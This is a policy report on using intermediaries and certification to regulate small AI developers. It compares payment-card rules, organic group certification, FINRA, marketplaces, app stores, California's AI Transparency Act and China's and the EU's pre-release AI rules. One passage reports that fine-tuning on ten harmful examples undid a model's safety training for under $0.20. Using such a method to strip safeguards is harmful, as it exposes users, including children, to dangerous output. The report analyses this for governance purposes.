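Anyone who accepts Visa or Mastercard must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the card companies introduced in 2004 to prevent the theft of card numbers. It applies to millions of businesses, but the card companies deal directly with hardly any of them. They hold the banks that process card payments responsible for merchants' compliance, and the banks require it in their contracts with merchants.

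Visa requires more proof from larger merchants. A merchant with more than six million Visa transactions a year needs a yearly assessment, usually by an outside assessor. Most smaller merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire, and some must also have an approved company scan their systems every three months. The questionnaire has a few dozen questions for a shop that leaves all card handling to a payment company, and a couple of hundred for one that stores card numbers.

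After a breach, the card companies charge the bank, which passes the bill to the merchant. A merchant who still does not comply can lose the ability to take cards. The bank can also add the merchant to a list that other banks check before they accept a new customer, and entries stay on it for five years. For an online shop, this is close to being shut down, and it does not require a court order.

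The questionnaire is the weak point, because a shopkeeper can tick every box without understanding the questions, and often nobody checks the answers until stolen card numbers are found for sale. Outside assessment does not guarantee security either. An assessor certified the retailer Target in September 2013, and within three months thieves had taken about 40 million card numbers from it. Verizon, which sells these assessments, found that only 27.9% of the organisations it examined stayed fully compliant throughout 2019.

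The standard has probably helped small shops most by leading them to give up the dangerous part of the work. A café that uses a payment company's terminal never holds a card number that anyone could steal. Similarly, the firm behind the homework tutor could send every message that mentions self-harm to a certified service run by a specialist, and an assessor would only have to check that the connection worked. This suits hazards that software can separate from the rest of the product, but the firm would still have to deal with bad explanations of fractions itself.

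### Organic farmers: one certificate for a whole group

A farmer with two hectares of cotton can rarely afford an annual inspection by an outside certifier. Organic programmes therefore let small farmers form a group that holds one certificate and inspects its own members.

The US rules, as set out in the eCFR (2026), the government's online code of regulations, require an internal inspector to visit every member at least once a year. The inspector must also compare each farm's yield with the group's sales, since a group that sells more organic cotton than its members grew must have got the rest elsewhere. The outside certifier reviews these internal reports, watches some of the internal inspectors at work, and visits a sample of the farms itself. For a group of n members, the minimum sample is the larger of

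1.4 × √n and 0.02 × n.

A group of 100 farmers gets 14 outside visits, one of 400 gets 28, and one of 2,500 gets 70. Above 4,900 members the 2% rule applies, so a group of 10,000 gets 200. The certifier must also visit every farm it considers high-risk and at least one in each of the group's production units.

The sample mainly tests the internal inspectors. If they have overlooked violations on 40 of a group's 400 farms, 28 random visits have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 40. With only eight such farms, the chance falls to 44%.

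The method was controversial in the United States. According to a USDA advisory document, the responsible administrator found in 2006 that inspecting "only a percentage of producers" broke the existing rules. The department let certifiers use group inspection again on an interim basis in 2007, and the Federal Register's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023) set specific requirements for groups.

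In the European Union, the internal inspector may be a member of the group and may therefore have to report a neighbour. To limit the harm this could cause, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/715* (2021) requires inspectors to sign a conflict-of-interest statement and renew it every year, and bars the manager of the control system from also being an inspector. Serious differences between internal and official findings count as a defect in the control system. For groups outside the Union, the rules published by EUR-Lex require the certifier to take laboratory samples from at least 2% of each group's members.

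The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/848* (2018) requires authorities to withdraw the certificate from the whole group if defects in the group's control system affect the integrity of the products. This gives honest farmers a reason to stop a cheating neighbour. But it also gives everyone in the group, including the internal inspector, a reason to hide the cheating from outsiders.

India has used group certification on the largest scale. According to the Ministry of Commerce & Industry's *Agriculture & Processed Food Products Export Development Authority (APEDA) refutes unfounded allegations* (2025), the government launched it in 2005 for small and marginal farmers. Krishi Jagran's *APEDA refutes misleading claims on organic cotton certification under NPOP* reports that by July 2025, 37 certifiers covered 4,712 groups with about 1.93 million farmers, or about 410 per group. Under the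 American formula, the certifiers would need to make roughly 137,000 visits a year instead of 1.93 million.

EU auditors who examined the Indian system in November 2022 found serious violations in 26 groups, according to Krishi Jagran's *Indian organic certification holds many weakness says European Union*. Many farmers did not know they belonged to a group, so the internal inspections of their farms can hardly have been real. In August 2024 the government told the upper house of parliament that small, scattered farms and the quality of group management made certification difficult (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

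Certifiers failed too. Krishi Jagran's *Organic certification standards in India under scrutiny* quotes a cotton trader who said that one certifier had issued 900 transaction certificates, the papers that accompany a sale, but had supporting documents for only 50. Farmers' groups had moved to that certifier after the authorities stopped another one. In 2024, press reports prompted unannounced audits of organic cotton. That December, a minister told the Rajya Sabha that officials had suspended one certifier for a year, terminated a grower group and filed a criminal complaint against its manager.

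Other fraudsters bypassed the certifiers and forged certificates themselves. DFU Publications' *GOTS obtains evidence against organic cotton fraud in India* describes forged certificates with QR codes that led to a copy of the government's website, where the forgeries appeared genuine. The forged certificates covered 20,000 tonnes of cotton.

Group certification could still suit some small AI developers. Suppose 400 firms build homework tutors on the same base model and sell them through the same store. The store could test every tutor each year, and an outside certifier could repeat 28 of the tests. The group would also need sales rules like the American ones for organic groups, which must market their members' crops centrally and whose members may not sell anything as organic outside the group unless they have their own certificate. A tutor maker that could also sell from its own website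 with the group's badge would have much less to lose by leaving.

### FINRA: compulsory membership

FINRA, the model for Hassabis's standards body, oversees about 3,200 American brokerage firms, roughly nine in ten of which have 150 or fewer registered brokers. The law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join. Individual brokers must also register, and most must pass an exam. FINRA therefore has a nearly complete list of the firms and brokers it regulates, which no AI regulator has.

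FINRA examines the riskiest firms every year and the rest at least once every four years. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled firm can no longer deal with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and hears appeals. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

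The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about half of the financial advisers caught in misconduct lost their jobs, and that 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record of misconduct were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. The researchers could find this only because the register tracks people from one employer to the next. An AI developer who started again under a new account name would leave no such record.

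FINRA may also be too lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, thinks the fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" and require them to set money aside for future claims. This is a good answer to the judgment-proof problem because it applies only to the firms most likely to need the money. But the consultancy SLCG found that FINRA restricted no firms in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it has an interest in finding bad brokers, but its count of zero is easy to check.

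FINRA looks like a good model for regulating large AI laboratories but a poor one for everyone else. It has more than 4,000 employees, more than one per member firm. At that ratio, a regulator would need about 125,000 staff to cover 100,000 AI developers. This overstates the requirement, because many FINRA employees monitor trading and never examine a firm, but even a tenth of that number would be 12,500.

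A broker is also much easier to shut out than an AI developer. Exchanges, and the clearing houses that complete trades, deal only with approved firms, so an expelled broker has nowhere to trade. A developer can publish a model without going through any such institution.

FINRA's most important feature is compulsory membership, which the AI industry's version may lack. Kahn cites a July Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering an AI body under the SEC. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that by the end of September, AI executives had met the president and endorsed a plan favouring self-regulation over government oversight. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted a voluntary start as pragmatic, but wanted a precise timetable for making the scheme mandatory.

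### Online marketplaces

Marketplaces such as Amazon and Temu have brought back the problem that UL solved in shops, because factories can now sell directly to customers overseas. About 4.6 billion low-value parcels entered the European Union in 2024, roughly 12 million a day, and customs officers can open very few.

Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has placed duties on online marketplaces. They must register with the authorities and require sellers to give the maker's name and address. For goods from outside the EU, sellers must also give the name and address of a responsible business inside it. Marketplaces must remove a dangerous product within two working days of an authority's order and deal with other safety complaints within three working days. They must also suspend sellers who repeatedly offer dangerous goods and tell buyers directly about recalls.

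Marketplaces do not have to test products or verify their safety before listing them. A seller can invent an address, or return under another name after a suspension. In 2024, shortly before the regulation applied, the trade association Toy Industries of Europe bought about a hundred toys from outside sellers on ten marketplaces and found that 80% broke EU safety rules. Its members compete with those sellers, and the sample was small, but the failure rate is too high to dismiss on those grounds. In July 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Temu had done too little to assess the risk of illegal products, after test purchases found unsafe baby toys and small electronics.

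American regulators have tried to make Amazon responsible as a distributor. In 2021 the Consumer Product Safety Commission brought a case over more than 400,000 products that outside sellers had sold through Amazon's warehouses, including hair dryers without protection against electrocution in water and carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound. Amazon replied that it only stored and shipped the goods. An administrative law judge ruled against the company in July 2023, and the Commission did the same on appeal in 2024, three years after bringing the case. The Commission then ordered Amazon to notify buyers and offer refunds, and Amazon sued in March 2025 to overturn the order.

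A separate US law, in force since June 2023, requires marketplaces to verify the identity of any outside seller with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over a year. The same requirement would be easy to extend to app stores and model hosts. It costs little, requires no judgement about safety, and gives the authorities someone to contact.

### Who could play this part for AI

AI developers also depend on larger companies, though no single one of them sees the whole product.

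| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can withhold | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hosts | Model files, descriptions, the uploader's account | Listing and downloads | Everything after the download |
| App stores | The developer's identity, the submitted app, complaints | Listing and in-app payments | A model on the developer's own server |
| Cloud providers | Who pays, how many chips, for how long | Computing power | Usually, what the customer computes |
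| Suppliers of model access | Every question and answer | Access, within minutes | Who is really behind an account |
| Public buyers | Whatever the contract makes the seller disclose | The contract | Products that no public body buys |
| Insurers | Application forms, audits, claims | Cover | Developers without insurance |

Companies that sell access to their models over the internet have the most control. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that a talking teddy bear from the small company FoloToy, which ran on an OpenAI model, told testers where to find knives and discussed sex. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access within days, and FoloToy took the bear off the market. No market-surveillance authority in the earlier sections acted nearly as fast. But FoloToy was selling the bear again before the end of the month, after doing its own safety review.

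These suppliers have also begun to check who their customers are. In April 2025 OpenAI started requiring organisations to provide a government-issued identity document to use some of its advanced models. Such checks discourage casual abuse much better than organised abuse. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude and copy its models' abilities.

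A supplier must also watch customers who fine-tune its models. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid the safety training of an OpenAI model, using the company's own fine-tuning service and costing less than $0.20. The supplier does still have the altered model, and can test it again.

Cloud providers are the usual candidates for "know your customer" checks, which require a company to verify a buyer's identity before selling to them, as banks do to prevent money laundering. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals for cloud providers to also keep records, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. Such oversight works best for customers who rent thousands of chips for months. Ansari notes that it is harder to apply to people who only use a model, because they send huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated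 by software, and inspecting each one intrudes on their privacy.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but it had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025. Even a strict version would have missed the tutoring firm, because fine-tuning a model on one chip for a weekend looks like any other small job, and the firm could do it on a gaming computer at home.

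Model hosts have a limited advantage because the public can see the same files. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from its payment processors. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. The ban made the models harder to find, but it moved much of the problem to a host with looser rules.

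App stores have more leverage over developers of consumer apps. Apple and Google know who their developers are, and removal from both stores would ruin most consumer apps. But the companies haven't always checked apps carefully. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress people in photographs, although both companies' rules forbid such content. The companies removed many of them after it published the list.

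A store's job would be easier if it only had to ask for a document. California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to have independent child-safety audits, according to WilmerHale. Apple could refuse a companion chatbot without an audit report, just as a shop refuses a lamp without a mark. But the homework tutor may not count as a companion chatbot, and the store would still not notice if a developer changed the model on its server after the audit.

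Public buyers can set almost any condition on a purchase, including certification, but they may use this power for purposes other than safety. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to put terms in their contracts requiring language models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Those terms have little to do with safety questions such as whether an AI tutor is safe for a suicidal child.

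Insurers created UL and might create an equivalent for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in July 2025, is trying to do so by combining its own standard for AI agents with outside audits and insurance for companies that pass. Other insurers have avoided the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI harms from general business cover.

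Fire insurers in the 1890s already covered the buildings that bad wiring burned down, so they had a financial reason to fund a testing laboratory. An insurer that excludes AI from its policies pays nothing when a chatbot gives bad advice, so it has no such reason. Exclusions might eventually lead developers to buy specialist cover, but only if schools, app stores or the law require it.

### Copies beyond an intermediary's reach

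All of these intermediaries lose control of a model once its developer publishes the weights. A model with eight billion parameters normally takes up about 16 gigabytes, which an ordinary home connection of 100 megabits per second can download in little more than 20 minutes. A compressed version of four or five gigabytes runs on a good laptop. Gomes names Ollama and LM Studio, free programs that let people run such models at home, where no host, cloud provider or supplier of access can monitor the questions or answers.

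Removing the original file doesn't help much once others have copied it. In February 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the weights remained available.

Ansari rated 20 ways to govern AI models in use and found that the technology needed for 15 was already in commercial operation. The rating assumes a cooperative company and a user without great resources. Fine-tuning defeats the safeguards built into a model, but those on the platform around it can remain. An app store can still reject an app that runs on a modified open-weight model, and a school can refuse to buy it. Intermediaries therefore keep most of their power over developers who want many ordinary customers, but lose it over people who want the model for themselves.

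Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models could make matters worse by pushing users towards foreign or unmonitored services. His indirect evidence includes the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of AI chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people get around restrictions, but neither shows how many do, or whether restricting models would cause more harm than it prevented. His preferred remedy, chips that can verify what they run, would not cover older hardware already in use.

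### The dispute over revoking licences in California

In 2024 California tried to extend an intermediary's duties down the chain of licences through its AI Transparency Act, SB 942. Developers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users had to put a hidden, machine-readable mark in images, video and audio, so that software could recognise the content as AI-made. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), developers also had to require by contract that licensees keep the marking function, and had to revoke the licence if they learned that a licensee had removed it.

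A company that rents out its model can cut off a customer by closing their account, but someone who has published weights under an open licence usually has no account to close and may have given up the right to revoke the licence. The copyright grant in the Apache 2.0 licence, which many open-weight models use, is "perpetual" and "irrevocable".

An amending bill, SB 1000, made this conflict public in June 2026. The draft removed the threshold of a million users, so the law would apply to individuals who publish models. It also gave developers 72 hours to revoke the licence of an identifiable licensee who broke the rules. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs opposed the revocation clause. They argued that people build on open software because nobody can withdraw it. They also argued that a notice in the documentation would be enough, since the law already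 bound anyone who modified a model and deployed it.

Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, called this a misreading of the licences. He wrote that permissive licences let anyone who passes the software on add further terms, which could include the ones California wanted. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires people to share their changes on the same terms, ends automatically for anyone who breaks it. He also said that the widely used AI systems were not open source, and that GitHub had named no system the law would block.

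Kühn is right that a developer could attach a termination clause to its next release, but the clause would not affect people who had already received the model under the old terms, and adding it would give up the permanence that the coalition wanted to protect. The GPL's automatic termination doesn't settle the matter either, because version 3 lets people run a program without accepting the licence. His last point applies much better to chatbots such as ChatGPT than to Black Forest Labs, which has released an image model under Apache 2.0. Someone who has a copy of that model and a permanent licence can keep using it whether or not purists would call it open source.

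The legislature largely gave way in the version that became law on September 30, as published by CalMatters (2026). Under that version, a developer who knows of a violation may either terminate the licence or notify the licensee within 72 hours. A licensee who gets a notice must fix the system or stop using it, and report back within 96 hours. If no satisfactory report arrives, the developer must tell the attorney general. Developers have no duty to monitor what licensees do. Violations cost $5,000 each, and for developers each day counts as a separate violation.

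This is a sensible compromise for licensees whom the developer knows, but it does nothing about people who downloaded the weights anonymously. Even a valid termination would only make their use unlawful, and someone would still have to find them and sue them. The blog post *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, written while the bill was pending, points out a related problem with the hidden mark. The law requires the mark to be extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible, but anyone who has the weights can disable the marking step in an afternoon.

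The final law dropped the user threshold, which leaves small developers worse off. If the homework tutor generates pictures of pizzas to explain fractions, the three-person firm may now have to mark the pictures and offer a free tool for recognising the marks. The firm is allowed to use someone else's tool, which makes the duty bearable.

Model hosts face the larger change. From January 1, 2027, an earlier amendment, described in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, bars them from knowingly offering a system that fails to place the required marks. Together with the removal of the threshold, this could apply to image models from any hobbyist in the world. The blog post predicts that hosts will filter uploads, block users in California, or demand a signed statement from everyone who uploads, rather than assess each model.

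### Private censors and barriers to entry

The main objection to intermediaries is that they will refuse far more products than the law requires, because one fine can exceed everything they earn from a small developer. Small developers also have no contact at the intermediary who might reconsider a refusal.

In July 2025, for example, payment companies put pressure on the game stores Steam and itch.io after a campaign group complained to them about games with sexual violence. Itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including many lawful ones unrelated to the complaint. No legislature had voted for this, and the developers had no court to appeal to. Individual merchants can be just as helpless. After a suspected theft of card data at a restaurant in Utah, its bank took about $10,000 from the owners' account to cover the card companies' penalties, although the owners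 said investigators had found no proof of a theft.

Relying on intermediaries can also protect incumbents. Apple, Google and Amazon sell AI products themselves, and they would be deciding whether their smaller competitors had the required documents. TechNet, an association of technology companies, raised the opposite concern about SB 1000, telling the Assembly committee that the bill made model developers police their own customers.

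Intermediaries should have as little to decide as possible. A retailer who checks a lamp for a safety mark doesn't have to judge whether the lamp is safe. If the law required an app store only to check a certificate number against a public register, and protected it from fines when the number was valid, the store would gain nothing from rejecting unusual products. Several competing laboratories should be able to issue the certificate, as they can for electrical goods. A developer who loses a listing should get a reason and a quick appeal to a public body, much as a broker can appeal a FINRA decision to the SEC.

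These protections address censorship better than cost. Somebody must still pay for the certificate, and a hobbyist who gives a model away earns no revenue from it. A short self-assessment, modeled on the payment-card rules, could reduce the cost for products that leave the dangerous functions to a certified supplier. For free models, the host could pay for a few automated tests with revenue from its business customers. Hosts would dislike the expense, and some might move to a country that doesn't require the tests.

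Intermediaries can already cut developers off under their own terms of service. Apple can remove an app and OpenAI can close an account without having to explain the reasons in detail. A law that specified what intermediaries must check and gave developers a right of appeal could leave small firms better protected than they are now, though a badly drafted law with vague duties and large fines would leave them less protected.

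## Rules that already apply before release in China and the European Union

An app store can ask small developers for a certificate number only if someone issues them, as China has done for generative AI since 2023. A company there must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering a chatbot or image generator to the public. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 but has postponed the duties involving pre-sale assessment to December 2027 and August 2028.

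### Filing in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content, enforces them. The first draft of the measures would have required everyone offering generative AI to the public to complete an assessment and a filing. According to Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, the final text limits this duty to services with "the capacity to guide public opinion or mobilize society". *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that in practice the duty still covers all public-facing AI services in China, including foreign ones. Tools that a company offers only to its own staff are exempt.

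According to Pi and colleagues, every applicant submits a business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and for the person responsible for the algorithm, and a security self-assessment. For a large model, the company also submits its user agreement, the rules its data labellers follow, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials at the local CAC office then discuss the application with the company and test the model, often over several rounds, although Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this stage. A successful applicant receives a filing number, and the CAC publishes the company's name in a periodic list.

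In February 2026, officials in Beijing said that filing there took two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city gives applicants one-on-one guidance. Two months is far shorter than the usual wait for a European medical-device certificate, but still long for a developer who releases four versions a year.

A company must report changes to its filed information within ten working days. The CAC's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 133 new filings and one change to an existing filing. More than 1,100 services had already filed by then, and AI companies update their models often, so either very few updates count as changes or very few companies report them.

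### The test behind the filing

The self-assessment follows a national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for large models. It lists 31 risks:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", from incitement to subvert state power to pornography
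- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright
- seven violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health or privacy
- two kinds of bad answers, inaccurate and unhelpful, in sensitive fields such as medicine

The company writes its own test questions to cover these risks and must update them at least monthly. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly. The main tests have numerical pass marks.

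| What the company tests | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by hand | None | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
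| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The company must also sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and exclude any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The third test in the table is meant to stop a model from passing by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. The test's questions must cover topics such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

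The Chinese standard is much closer to the precise specification for an HIV test than anything European standards bodies have written for AI. An engineer can run the tests and know whether the model passed. But a company that writes its own questions can write easy ones, and officials have to catch this in their own testing. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, thinks it is unclear whether officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

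The pass mark also does not reflect which questions a model gets wrong. The question bank must include at least 50 questions on incitement to subvert the state, but only 20 on endangering someone's physical or mental health. In a bank of 2,000, those 20 make up 1%, so a homework tutor could give a dangerous answer to every question about self-harm and still easily reach 90%. For services suitable for minors, the standard also requires that guardians can limit usage time and that the service actively displays wholesome content, but these measures would not help a suicidal pupil much.

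### Registration for apps built on a filed model

China has a lighter procedure, called registration, for apps that directly use a model someone else has already filed. The local CAC office handles registration. 朱 and 吕, two lawyers at the Chinese firm JT&N, explain in *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026) that officials mainly learn from registration who runs the app, which model it uses, what it offers and how its operator will keep it safe. The operator must then display the model's name and number in the app or on its product page.

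Suppose the three-person firm launches its homework tutor in China. If the tutor sends pupils' questions over the internet to a model that has already been filed, the firm only needs to register, even if it writes standing instructions for the model and connects it to a library of textbooks. If the firm downloads an open-weight model that nobody has filed and runs it on its own server, it generally needs a full filing, with thousands of test questions and a keyword library.

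According to 朱 and 吕, no public rule specifies how much fine-tuning a company can do before it needs a filing rather than a registration. They advise companies to consider whether the weights have changed, whether the model can do substantially different things, who controls it and who is responsible for what it produces. The tutoring firm changed the weights, so it would have to ask its local office, and another office might answer differently.

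These rules make it much cheaper for a small firm to rent a large company's model than to run its own. This gives the regulator an intermediary to rely on but makes small firms dependent on companies that may compete with them. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the national standard.

Using a filed model reduces an operator's paperwork but not its responsibility. *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security warned that filing is an entry procedure and "not proof of safety". The operator of a public app must register it and assess its safety separately, even if the underlying model already has a filing number.

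Some local governments also pay companies to comply. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to RMB 1 million, about €120,000, for each registered algorithm. In the earlier example, the tutoring firm gained €26,000 a year by ignoring the rules. A subsidy of this size would easily make compliance more profitable, but it would be expensive to offer to 100,000 developers.

### What the official counts show

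The number of filings and registrations has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025, 朱 and 吕 give those for April, and the CAC's notice gives those for October.

| Date | Filed services | Registered apps |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

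Registrations rose from about 24 apps a month in the first four months of 2026 to about 71 a month in the next six. The CAC launched a campaign against AI abuses in April and made failure to file or register one of its first targets, so fear of punishment may well explain part of the increase. Growth in the number of apps may explain the rest.

The two totals add up to 2,200, which seems very low. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports that founders set up 55,000 new generative AI companies in China in those six months. Many of these companies have probably not launched anything, and others sell only to businesses or use AI internally, so a company that hasn't filed isn't necessarily breaking the law. The CAC doesn't publish an estimate of how many services ought to file, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate. It also doesn't publish how many applicants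 failed, withdrew or gave up, or how often a filed service later caused harm.

China's older register of algorithms also covers recommendation systems and AI-generated media. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. About three-quarters of the organisations had only one entry, from which the researchers infer that most participants are small. This is plausible, but having few entries doesn't prove that an organisation is small, since DeepSeek had only two. One model can also appear twice. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* explains that Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for consumers and once for business clients.

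Outsiders cannot easily investigate further, because the Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the algorithm register as a series of Word documents with no search function and keeps the self-assessments and test results secret.

### Enforcement against unfiled apps

The CAC reported in July that the first stage of its campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products (新华网, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作*, 2026). This is ten times the number of services that had filed or registered by April. But the campaign also targeted weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. The CAC gave no breakdown, so the total could include thousands of unregistered apps or only a few hundred.

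Published cases show how officials treat small operators. In 新华网's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), the CAC describes a company in Jiangsu whose two websites passed users' questions on to several other companies' models without a security assessment. The local office issued a warning and ordered the company to correct this and discipline those responsible. A company in Sichuan ran a small chat and image program inside the messaging app WeChat without an assessment or the required labels, and officials ordered the program offline. This pattern of mild first penalties fits Ayres and Braithwaite's account, but the CAC selected the cases, so they may not be typical.

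Intermediaries such as app stores handle much of the daily enforcement. Huawei's app store now checks every generative AI app's filing and labels. Pi and colleagues report that some stores had already removed apps without an algorithm number. A small developer in China also needs a licence or official record to run a website, and the government can block foreign sites. The CAC therefore has far more control over who reaches the public than any European authority. A democracy that copied only the filing requirement would get much weaker enforcement.

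Officials know less about what happens after filing. In 2026 the Ministry of Public Security inspected services that had already been filed and registered. It found that most operators concentrated on stopping the model from saying the wrong thing and had no verifiable control over how their data moved and who used it. Operators most often faked compliance by buying security equipment and leaving it unused, or by writing rules that nobody followed.

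### Model weights offered only for download

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude research and development that doesn't provide such a service. A company that only publishes a model's weights therefore seems not to need a filing, while anyone who runs the weights as a public chatbot does. Özcan and colleagues write that the measures apply to both open and closed models, which is true once someone offers the model as a service.

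The Chinese government could stop a release. Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes from the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. Officials also have reasons to welcome such releases. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* points out that government and military users can run open weights offline on classified data, without depending on a foreign supplier that might cut them off.

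People who adapt open models for profit face more legal risk. In a Chinese copyright case that Just Security describes, the court's reasoning suggests that modifying or commercialising a model can turn a neutral technology provider into an active contributor to infringement. The tutoring firm does both, while a volunteer who uploads a fine-tuned model for free only modifies it. A foreign user who downloads that model never deals with the CAC. China's filing system therefore gives other countries little protection from dangerous Chinese weights, even though it controls Chinese chatbots closely.

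### High-risk systems in the European Union

Most AI products in the European Union need no assessment before sale. The AI Act's strict duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI in products such as medical devices, for which safety law already requires an outside check. The second is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. A listed system is exempt if it performs only a minor task, such as sorting incoming documents, and doesn't profile people, but its maker must document why it qualifies.

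In education, the high-risk list includes systems that decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned or watch for cheating in exams. Tutoring software sold to parents to help children with homework is probably not high-risk. If the firm sells the same software to schools to mark pupils' work and choose their next lessons, it probably is. The classification depends on the intended purpose, which the maker states in its instructions and advertising, so a firm could avoid the duties by writing that its software is not for grading. Few head teachers would expect it, but a school that used the software for grading anyway could take on the maker's duties itself.

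The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, keep records and arrange for human oversight (the costs were estimated earlier). It must then carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and, for most of the listed uses, register the system in an EU database.

For nearly everything in Annex III, the maker assesses its own system, with no outside check before sale. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do this only if they fully follow harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has officially adopted for this purpose. Otherwise they need a notified body. AI in a medical device or similar product goes through that product's usual procedure, which generally also involves a notified body.

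The Act partly solves the problem of updates. If a system keeps learning after sale, its maker can describe the expected changes in the original assessment, and those changes will not require a new assessment. This provision probably covers a tutor that adjusts its difficulty to each class, but probably not the replacement of a product's whole base model.

### Late standards and postponed duties

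A maker that follows a harmonised standard gets the presumption of conformity, but only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish the AI standards by April 2025. The first one did not appear until July 2026.

The subject matter explains part of the delay. The Act covers harm to health, safety and "fundamental rights", of which the EU's charter contains fifty. Pouget and Zuhdi report that the standards bodies didn't want to decide how much discrimination or loss of privacy is acceptable, because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and digital-rights groups agreed that such decisions belong in the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the Commission set the thresholds itself. For example, it could require further investigation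 if a system for evaluating employees consistently scored one group 20% lower than another.

Without a standard, a small firm has to work out for itself what the law means by a system that people can "effectively" oversee. Pouget and Zuhdi warn that similar uncertainty in the EU's data protection law hurt small and medium-sized firms disproportionately. Large companies can pay lawyers to interpret the law and can defend that interpretation if an official disagrees.

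If no harmonised standard exists, face-recognition companies cannot assess their own products and must use a notified body (an outside certifier), so the delay in standards subjects them to a stricter check. But notified bodies were delayed too. When the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in November 2025, it cited the missing standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and certifiers.

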